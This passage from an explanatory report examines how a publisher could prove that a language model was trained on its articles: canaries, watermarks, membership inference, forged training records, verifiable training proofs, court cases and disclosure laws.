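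Suppose the regional publisher and its news portal post the same article with different canaries. A canary adds only a few tokens to an 800-token article, so the two copies are near-duplicates and the provider keeps only one. If the portal's copy ranks higher, the provider discards the publisher's copy and its canary, even though it collected both pages. This could happen to most of the archive.

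*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui et al.) tests which watermarks survive two common deduplication filters, using 10 million tokens from an open training corpus. One filter deletes long passages that recur in different documents, such as a shared run of 50 tokens. The other compares whole documents and removes one of any pair whose similarity exceeds 0.8, where 1 means identical.

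| Mark | Filter for recurring passages | Filter for similar documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random string of 10 characters, 10 copies | Survived because it was too short | Survived (highest similarity 0.29) |
| Identical passage of 100 tokens, 25 copies | Lost about half its copies | Survived (0.63) |
| Invented fact, 25 differently worded documents | Survived | Survived (0.48) |

A long canary is easier to detect in a model but more likely to be filtered out. Random text breaks into small pieces, so 80 random characters can come to about 50 tokens, which may be long enough for a filter for recurring passages to catch.

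Meeus and colleagues note that most developers deduplicate whole documents, which leaves copyright traps in place. Filters based on fixed rules or on how predictable a text is did not affect the traps either. Deduplicating shorter sequences would remove them, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* proposes replacing four of the 100 tokens in each copy of a trap, so that two copies rarely share an unbroken run of 50. This lowered the average AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

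Even basic cleaning can erase a mark. Cui and colleagues removed links and non-English characters before applying their filters. This step would destroy marks made of Cyrillic lookalikes and probably those made of invisible characters.

A watermark in the wording can be lost if the provider has the text rewritten before training. Many providers now have a language model rewrite web pages, for example in the style of a textbook, and train on the result. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call such rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes one rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens. Providers do this to train a better model, but a rewrite also replaces the publisher's green tokens with another model's choices. It would probably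 drop a meaningless reference number, and it leaves little of the original wording to extract. The original articles can still leave a trace if the provider also trains on them.

Weinberg's SIGIL paper, *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), reports an AUC above 0.86, even after full paraphrasing, for canaries that influence a text's topic as well as its wording. Like the other SIGIL results, this figure comes from simulations. Weinberg took the strength of each canary from earlier studies, so the figure shows how well detection would work if such canaries behaved as assumed.

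A mark that reaches the model can also fade during later training. In the experiment with the invented pie, the model's loss on the planted facts was 5.4 standard deviations below its average loss on the alternatives after pretraining, and 4.6 below after fine-tuning on trivia questions. The decline was small, but Cui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models forget random strings more readily than facts.

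### Whether the tester sees the right model

The provider also controls the interface, so it can withhold token probabilities or filter the model's answers. It may have replaced the disputed model by the time a judge allows the test, or it may send some requests to a smaller model. *DAWN* (2019), a scheme for proving that someone has copied a model, includes a check for such substitutions. An accused party that contests the verdict gives its model to the judge in confidence, and the judge confirms that the submitted model answers a set of inputs exactly as the public interface does. Because a chatbot's generated answers vary by chance, the judge would have to compare token probabilities instead and allow for small numerical differences.

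### Deliberate avoidance

A provider can also try to remove marks, and research suggests that it would often succeed. In *Mendata*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) removed radioactive marks from training pictures while keeping the resulting classifiers accurate. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) studied models that several participants train jointly through a central server. When the server acted against the watermark, its trace disappeared in every setting they tested. Cui and colleagues found that a filter aimed at marks could detect random strings and repeated passages, but not invented facts, which read like the rest of the training data.

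A judge may think worse of a provider that removed marks on purpose than of one that removed them while cleaning its data. The test can't show which happened, because the string is missing either way.

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues examined avoidance in a legal dispute. A prosecutor presents a text and argues from the model's behaviour that the accused trained on it. The accused may have paraphrased the text before training. The judge can't inspect the training data and has to decide by comparing a membership score with a fixed threshold. The researchers argue that the verdict is reliable only if the score stays almost the same when a paraphrase replaces the text.

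To test this, they fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on text from five sources, including Wikipedia and medical papers. They then repeated the fine-tuning with paraphrases, and again with paraphrases without names, numbers and dates. The table shows averages over the five sources for low-rank fine-tuning. A panel of language models scored how useful the fine-tuned models' answers were.

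| | Original text | Paraphrases | Paraphrases without names, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC of eight membership attacks | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Power of the strongest attack at a 1% false positive rate | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| Usefulness score | 49.5 | 52.8 | 49.1 |

The membership scores clearly dropped, but the evidence that the paraphrases kept the data's usefulness is weaker. The model scored 47.8 before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the original text added only 1.7 points, so there was little usefulness to lose. Paraphrasing also worked less well when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, which left an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. But Ertan and colleagues point out that a signal of this size is still hard to use in court if paraphrasing shifts the scores too much for any threshold to be dependable.

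The experiments covered membership attacks, not canaries, green-list watermarks or extraction. Paraphrasing would probably harm these three tests at least as much as it harms membership attacks, since they depend on exact strings or particular words. Invented facts should do better, because a good paraphrase preserves them.

### Why a negative result clears nobody

When a test finds nothing, the provider may not have used the articles. It may also have used them and lost the mark in cleaning, trained on too few copies, rewritten the text or hidden the evidence behind an output filter. How much a negative result should count depends on the test's power. With π again for the chance, before the test, that training took place:

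chance that the provider used the articles after a negative result = π × (1 − power) / (π × (1 − power) + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate))

Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model was trained on the data, and the test has a false positive rate of 1%. A negative result lowers that chance to about 5% if the test's power is 95%, but only to about 48% if its power is 10%.

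The publisher can't calculate the test's power for a commercial model, because it depends on how the provider processed and trained on the data. A provider that wants to rely on a negative result should show that the same test can detect strings that were in the training data. For example, it could name other random strings that it knows appeared there about as often as the publisher's canary would have, and let the verifier test for those. If the test misses them too, its failure to find the canary is only weak evidence that the canary wasn't in the training data.

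### How a data owner could make a false accusation

The bound on false positives assumes that the publisher drew its canary at random before the provider trained the model. Suppose the publisher waits until the model is released, computes the loss on every nine-digit number, and finds that 123456789 has the lowest. It then adds that number to its pages and claims the number has been there for years. The number ranks first out of a billion, so the formula gives a p-value of one in a billion. But the real false positive rate is 100%, because some number always ranks first.

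A similar trick works with watermark keys. If someone tries 1,000 keys on a model that never trained on the articles, the best key will typically have a p-value of about 0.001.

A dated commitment would expose a publisher that picked its number after the model's release, but it does not prove that the publisher drew the number at random. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a related dispute, in which an accuser says that a suspect model is a copy of its own. As evidence, the accuser presents inputs to which both models give the same telltale answers. Even when the accuser had to commit to these inputs before the suspect model existed, it could win against models that were not copies by choosing inputs that mislead almost any model of that type. Such false claims succeeded against all five schemes tested and against Amazon's commercial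 image recognition service.

A publisher could also rig a canary test. It could use today's models to find a number that they all predict easily, then commit to that number and publish it. Because language models resemble one another, next year's models would probably rank it near the top too, whether or not they trained on it. The low p-value would therefore not be evidence of training, even though the publisher did commit to the number in advance.

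Selective reporting also invalidates the guarantee. If a publisher plants many canaries and reports only the one that tested positive, a judge who doesn't know about the others will think the error rate is much lower than it is.

An owner could also leak its mark, for example by posting its string on a public forum that the provider is free to use, and then present the result as proof that the provider used its news site. This breaks the condition, set by Zhang and colleagues, that the string must not influence anything else in the training data. The string will rank near the top even if the provider deleted everything from the news site. An owner could do the same with watermarked articles by uploading them to a free dataset. A verifier can search web archives for other copies, but not private collections.

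Misreported outputs are the main danger with extraction, because there is no secret key to check. A screenshot may show a chatbot reciting an article but leave out the earlier message in which the user pasted it. An owner could also hide failed attempts. If the owner reports 10 prompts but tried 10,000, the true bound on the false positive rate is 1,000 times the stated one.

### A protocol the judge can check

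The publisher can rule out most of these abuses by following a fixed order:

1. The publisher and a witness, such as a notary, define the set of possible strings or keys. A random draw then selects the one the publisher will use, either by the witness's hand or in the witness's presence.
2. Before publication, the publisher lodges a timestamped commitment to the secret and to the list of pages that will carry it.
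3. The publisher also fixes the test statistic, the comparison strings or keys, and the p-value that will count as an accusation.
4. Before running any test, the publisher enters it in a register kept by the witness, and it later reports every result.
5. When the dispute arises, the publisher reveals the secret to the verifier, who checks it against the commitment, runs the queries and keeps the full record.

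The parties can arrange the draw so that neither has to trust the other. The publisher picks a nine-digit number in private and commits to it. The witness then announces a random number, and the canary is the sum of the two, dropping any tenth digit. For example, 312,904,118 and 143,940,082 give 456-844-200. If the witness's number is random, the sum is random too, whatever the publisher picked. The witness never learns the canary. If the provider might accuse the witness of helping the publisher, the parties can instead take the second number from a public lottery draw on a date they name in advance.

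*DAWN* suggests making the commitment with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-3, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. A nine-digit number needs extra protection, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all billion possibilities and find the match. The publisher should add a long random code to the number before computing the fingerprint, and reveal both later. If the publisher posts the fingerprint where others can verify the date, a judge can confirm that it is older than the model. Under *DAWN*'s rule for competing claims to a model, the earlier commitment wins. The same rule could settle a dispute between two sites that claim the same string.

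A publisher could make 50 separate commitments, open the most favourable and not disclose the rest, because a commitment doesn't reveal how many others the publisher has made. The publisher should instead make a single commitment to the whole list of strings and keys, and leave a sealed copy of the list with the witness. The sealed copy also protects the evidence if the publisher loses its files or goes out of business.

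Liu and colleagues argue that a judge should set one threshold for all claims before receiving any. Fixing the test statistic in advance is harder, because a publisher marking its pages today doesn't know what model interfaces will return in three years. It can commit to an order of preference, such as the canary's rank by loss if the verifier can get token probabilities, and the number of correct completions if not. The publisher must choose the statistic before querying the model with the secret string.

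The verifier should use a new account, with web search off and no uploaded files or saved instructions. Liu and colleagues note that in their setting the judge needs only ordinary access to the suspect model and doesn't have to tell its owner about the test. A provider that doesn't know about the test will find it hard to treat the verifier's queries differently from those of other customers.

An extraction test doesn't use a randomly drawn secret, but the publisher can still commit to the passages, the prompts and the number of attempts before it sends the first query. In tests that do use a secret string, no protocol can stop the publisher from leaking it, but the publisher at least has to explain any copy found outside the pages it committed to.

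### Fifty keys and twenty models

Suppose the publisher gives each of 50 sections of its site a separate key and tests every key on 20 models. That makes 1,000 tests. If none of the models trained on the articles, a threshold of 1% would produce ten false accusations on average. To keep the chance of even one false accusation at 1%, the publisher divides 1% by the number of tests:

threshold per test = 0.01 / (50 × 20) = 10⁻⁵

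If each of 1,000 tests has a 10⁻⁵ chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁵, or 1%. This bound, used in the Bonferroni correction, holds even when the tests are not independent, for example when the publisher tests one key on several related models.

The correction makes detection harder. A canary that ranks first among 10,000 strings has a p-value of 10⁻⁴, which is no longer low enough. The verifier needs at least 99,999 alternatives to reach 10⁻⁵. In a watermark test that relies on a bell curve, the excess of green tokens must be 4.3 standard deviations instead of 2.3, which takes more than three times as much text for a trace of the same strength.

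The publisher can partly offset the stricter threshold by planning ahead. If it pools the results for all 50 keys, it runs only one test per model and the threshold rises to 0.0005, but a positive result no longer identifies the section. It can also give most of the permitted error to the test it cares about most. A threshold of 0.008 for one key on one model leaves 0.002 for the other 999 tests, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ each. The publisher must register this division before it sees any results. Leaving out 49 keys afterwards does not raise the threshold, because the correction counts every test the publisher ran.

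### The provider's "proof of repudiation"

A provider may dispute a positive result with its own evidence. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a proof of repudiation, which is a training record that purports to show that the model was trained without the disputed item.

At each step of training, the provider adjusts the model's parameters using a small batch of examples. A training record lists the batches and the parameters after each step, so a verifier can repeat any step and check that the result matches the record within a small tolerance. To deny using an item, the provider leaves the model unchanged but alters the true record, replacing every batch that contains the item with another that changes the parameters in almost the same way.

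Kong and colleagues tried this with small image classifiers. They counted a forged record as valid if membership attacks gave the same results on the original model and the model the record produced. By this standard, they could repudiate at least 98.8% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small colour photographs.

Such a record shows only that the provider could have obtained the model without the item. Kong and colleagues argue that this is enough to raise a reasonable doubt, which is the standard for criminal trials. But in a US civil case, the publisher has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not.

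A careful verifier may also recognise the forgery. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged records with the tiny numerical differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a training step. If the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones, or about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in training large models. If the forger had to replace only one example in a batch of 100, the errors in bfloat16 were sometimes no larger than honest ones.

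The verifier also has to set the right tolerance. Suliman and colleagues found that an honest record made on one type of graphics chip could differ by up to 10⁻⁶ from a repeat on another type. A verifier that allowed only 10⁻⁸, the typical error on its own chip, would reject an honest provider.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) uses mathematical bounds to show that only a very small share of possible data could produce nearly the same training step, which supports the view that forging is difficult. The bounds cover a single step, so they don't rule out a forger making an error in one step and correcting it in a later one.

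*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) recommends that whoever trains a model commit to the data used at each step, which binds them to that data without making it public. If the provider made these commitments during training, it could not tailor its training record to a later accusation.

A canary is the hardest item for a provider to deny training on. Kong and colleagues could not forge valid training records that left out outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data, because no other examples change the model in the same way. A random number is an outlier by design, and nothing else in the training data makes 456-844-200 more probable. A forged record also leaves the p-value unchanged. If the model never trained on the canary, then the canary ranked first among 10,000 by a 1-in-10,000 coincidence, and the judge can weigh that against the possibility that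 the record is false or the string leaked.

This argument may not hold for very large models, because they train on batches of up to millions of tokens, in which one page has almost no effect. Replacing a page might cause an error too small to notice at any single step, even if the page contains a canary. The verifier could instead repeat a long stretch of training from the record, without resetting the parameters at each step, and check whether the canary still rises in the ranking. This would take a lot of computation, and neither Kong and colleagues nor Suliman and colleagues tested a model of that size.

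A watermarked article should be easier to replace than a canary because it reads like ordinary news, but the trace comes from many articles, and the provider would have to replace all of them. In fine-tuning, where marked text can fill much of a batch, the resulting errors should be easy to see. The verifier can also use the secret key to count green tokens in the texts listed in the record. An excess would show that the marked articles are still there. If there is no excess, chance is the provider's only explanation for the model's preference for green tokens, and the watermark's p-value measures how unlikely that is.

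A forged record is of little use against extraction. If the provider removes every copy of a passage from the record, it has to explain how the model can reproduce several hundred words that were supposedly not in its training data. A true record showing the same passage on a website the provider had licensed would be a much better defence.

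## Records, court inspection and disclosure duties

A provider that kept its training data could answer the regional publisher's question by searching that data for the articles. If the search finds them, the verifier can usually accept the result, because a provider has little reason to falsely admit using them. If the search finds nothing, the verifier has to trust that the provider searched everything it used.

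### Training transcripts

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the provider give the verifier a transcript of the training run. It contains the data in the order the model processed it, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved along the way. The verifier checks it in three ways:

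1. It repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results with the saved ones, allowing for small hardware differences.
2. It takes a sample of the training texts and compares the model's loss on them with its loss on held-out text. Models briefly overfit to what they have just processed, so the advantage of a training text should peak at the next checkpoint.
3. It recomputes the random seed that set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The provider must derive this seed from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, so changing one letter in one article would have produced a completely different order.

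According to Choi and colleagues, the third check rules out the forged records that Kong and colleagues used for repudiation, because a forger can no longer choose convenient batches. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated segments. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and some of the checks also worked on Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

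The method developed by Choi and colleagues is weak at detecting data that the provider used but left out of the transcript. Repeating a segment of the training revealed an undeclared addition of 5% computer code, about 25 million tokens. If the publisher's articles made up the same share of that segment as of a training set like Llama 3's, the segment would contain about 1,300 tokens from them, or less than two articles. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

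They assume that the verifier doesn't know which texts the provider has hidden. The publisher does know which texts to look for, so a verifier with the checkpoints could rank the publisher's canary at each one and see when it starts to stand out. The experiments did not test this. The verifier would also need access to the provider's trade secrets and hardware that can repeat part of the training run.

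In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the provider's software writes a signed record of every update during training. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data batch and of the model before and after the update, and is linked to the previous entry. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check them. The verifier can then ask whether a particular text was in the training data. In tests on models with 100 million to two billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to training time in the largest distributed runs.

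The chance of catching a hidden addition depends on how many updates it affects. If an undeclared archive affects 500 updates and the software reruns each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of rerunning at least one of those 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. But with batches of 16 million tokens, the publisher's whole archive would fit into three updates, and the chance would fall to about 3%. Checking a larger share of updates would raise it but require more computation.

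The practical version also assumes that the provider cannot forge or alter the program that signs the records, even though that program runs on the provider's own computers. Liu and Sharma protect against a false claim that a text was withheld only when the verifier can see both the training data and the model. Even then, the data could contain a slightly altered copy that a search for the publisher's exact wording would miss.

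### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training. The provider publishes commitments to its data and to the finished model, then proves that training on the committed data produced the model. It can then prove the answer to a question about the data, such as whether any training picture resembles one of a photographer's.

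Such an audit can show that the provider left out a work and any close copies that the similarity measure catches. In a test on 1,020 pictures of flowers, it cost $108, or about 10 cents a picture. At the same price per document, auditing a training set like Llama 3's would cost nearly $2 billion. The experiments used only small image classifiers and recommendation systems. The method also allows training to start from a public model, and the proof doesn't cover that model's training data.

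*VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to low-rank fine-tuning of language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with three to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take up to three days on one graphics processor, which is manageable in a dispute over fine-tuning. But the proof treats the underlying model as fixed, so it can't show whether the publisher's articles were in the pretraining data.

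In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only the finished model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The provider commits to the model before seeing the texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *zkLLMPoT* estimates 131 seconds per proof for a 512-token text, by adding up measurements of the model's components.

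Despite its name, this kind of "proof of training" doesn't show what data the provider used. It could still help the publisher, because a canary test needs these losses. Ranking a canary among 10,000 strings, with one proof for each, would take about 15 days on one processor. The judge could verify the provider's figures without the provider handing over its model. The provider would still have to show that the committed model is the one behind its chatbot.

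For the largest models, verification of training exists only as a design. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that the provider publish a fingerprint of its dataset, starting parameters and model structure before training. During the run, the provider would also commit to intermediate results, while an auditor's device recorded traffic between the machines. The auditor could then demand proofs for randomly chosen steps.

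They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Can it show that an article was left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus repeated segments | No, a few articles are too small an addition to detect |
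| Signed record, Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Exact text only, if the signing program is secure |
| Proof of training, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Small image models | $108 for 1,020 pictures | Yes, in principle, but not yet for language models |
| Proof of fine-tuning, *VeriLoRA* | 13 billion | 2–4 minutes per step | At most from the fine-tuning data |
| Proof of loss, Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds per text | No |
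| Pretraining design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None | Estimated 2–10% of training | In principle |

All methods of verifying training data depend on records or commitments the provider makes before or during training. If a model has already been trained, the publisher can usually obtain only the files the provider happened to keep.

### What the plaintiffs inspected in New York

In the New York litigation, the plaintiffs got access to OpenAI's training data through discovery, the stage at which US courts can make each side hand over evidence. OpenAI let the news publishers' lawyers and experts search the data on two virtual machines that it controlled.

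The plaintiffs told the court in a November 2024 letter that they had spent more than 150 hours searching that month when OpenAI engineers erased their search data on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names. The plaintiffs said they could no longer use it to show where their articles had been used to build the models. They did not accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately. OpenAI denied losing any files and blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested.

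A group of book authors, whose case later moved to New York, agreed to inspect the data only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, and to bring no recording devices. Such rules protect trade secrets and other people's copyrighted text, but they also prevent outside experts from checking the search independently.

An inspection also can't recover what the provider has deleted. OpenAI had deleted two datasets of books, known as Books1 and Books2, before the authors sued. Plaintiffs then have to reconstruct what the files contained from emails, download logs and testimony.

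Inspection can still identify individual works, which a pooled canary or watermark test can't. The dispute over how many works the plaintiffs' experts tied to training shows how detailed the results can be, but also that more than 40% of the claimed works can remain in doubt after years of discovery. A missing match, like a negative test result, doesn't prove that OpenAI never collected the article.

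The court also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These can show how often the chatbot reproduces articles, but a reproduced article may have come from a web search instead of training.

The case now depends mainly on the law. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the news organisations have asked the judge not to rule that training on their articles is fair use. Rijo reports that the ruling was still pending in early November 2026.

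If the judge sides with OpenAI and Microsoft, showing that they trained on an article will not be enough to win a copyright claim over training in that court. The source of the copy could still matter, as could the distinction between training and retrieval. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

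### How courts have treated extracted text

The strongest ruling for a data owner came from Munich. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce much of the text. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and found that the models had memorised them. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. The court held that both the memorised lyrics in the models and the outputs infringed copyright. OpenAI has appealed.

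Two US rulings from June 2025 instead held that the training at issue was fair use, although the judge in one of them, *Kadrey v. Meta*, stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In that case, even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. In the other case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text.

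Neither judge in these rulings needed extraction to prove training, because the companies' own records and admissions had already established that they used the books. The rulings therefore don't show that extraction fails as proof. The Munich court also started from lyrics in the training data and asked whether the model had memorised them. The regional publisher would be asking a court to reason the other way, from the output to the training data.

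*Bartz* also shows that authors may have to rely on a provider's word about what it trained on. The judge did not accept that fair use covered Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company settled that claim for $1.5 billion. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it trained no deployed model on them. Destroying the files will make the certificate harder for authors to check, unless someone has kept a list of the files' fingerprints.

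A British court disagreed with the Munich court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because the model did not store or reproduce them.

US courts have not yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, think that under current law courts will most likely take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfactory as policy. They argue that existing law offers little guidance because a model's parameters hold statistical relationships that may or may not produce the text on a given attempt. Lemley has represented defendants in several generative AI copyright cases, including Meta and Anthropic.

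Their standard is much stricter than what is needed to prove that a model was trained on particular data. If the publisher needs 3,000 attempts to extract one distinctive paragraph, the result may be excellent evidence that the model was trained on that paragraph. But few people would call the extraction straightforward, and one paragraph isn't the whole article. A canary test with a p-value of one in a billion could prove that the model was trained on the publisher's data without showing that it contains a copy of anything except the canary.

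No court appears to have ruled on a canary or statistical watermark offered as evidence of training. The closest case is *Getty*, in which some generated pictures included imitations of the company's visible watermarks. The judge found limited trade mark infringement, but the finding did not rely on a secret key or a calculated error rate.

A US federal judge deciding whether to admit a canary test would consider its known or potential error rate, among other factors. The test's bound on false positives should help the publisher on that factor, but the publisher would still need to prove that it drew the string at random and didn't publish it elsewhere.

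### What disclosure laws reveal

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, has issued a template for the summary. Providers must name large public datasets and, for text they scraped themselves, list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027.

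The publisher might learn something from this list, because a site with 50,000 articles is far larger than most and would probably be in the top 10% if the provider scraped most of it. A novelist's single-page site probably wouldn't be. The list doesn't show which articles the provider took from a domain or whether they survived cleaning. If a domain is missing, the provider could still have got its text from a news portal or another dataset. The Act's recitals say that the AI Office should check whether providers meet their obligations without making a "work-by-work assessment" of the data. An owner therefore can't use the summary to find out whether a provider used a particular work.

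California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is less useful for this purpose. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the amount of data (which can be a range), whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law doesn't require developers to list web domains or works, or to tell an owner whether they used a particular article.

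### Proposals to shift the burden of proof

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the owner of a work ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena if they believe in good faith that a developer used the work. The subpoena would order the developer to hand over records that identify the copies used. If the developer did not comply, the court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. An owner could find out whether a single work was used without a full lawsuit, but would have to trust that the records were complete.

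A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would make it easier to prove in court that an AI provider used a protected work. The court would presume use if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made it plausible, unless the provider proved otherwise. The presumption could apply to a single work. It would not give the work's owner access to the training data, but a provider might have to disclose records to defend itself.

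Much would depend on what counts as an indication. A long passage that matches the publisher's article should qualify, as should a canary that ranks first among 10,000 random strings. If courts also accepted membership inference with a false positive rate of 10%, about one in ten providers that had not used the work would have to prove that they hadn't.

That proof would be difficult even for an honest provider. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), which discusses models trained on the output of other models, suggests that developers keep fingerprinted lists of their datasets, their licences, and a record of how each model descends from earlier ones. It also proposes that courts use membership inference only to corroborate other evidence. But a provider that wrote its list after the dispute began could omit the publisher's articles, and even a list made before training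 doesn't prove that the provider used nothing else. With current methods, a provider cannot prove cryptographically that it left one article out of a large pretraining run, so a court would have to decide how complete the provider's ordinary records must be to overcome the presumption.
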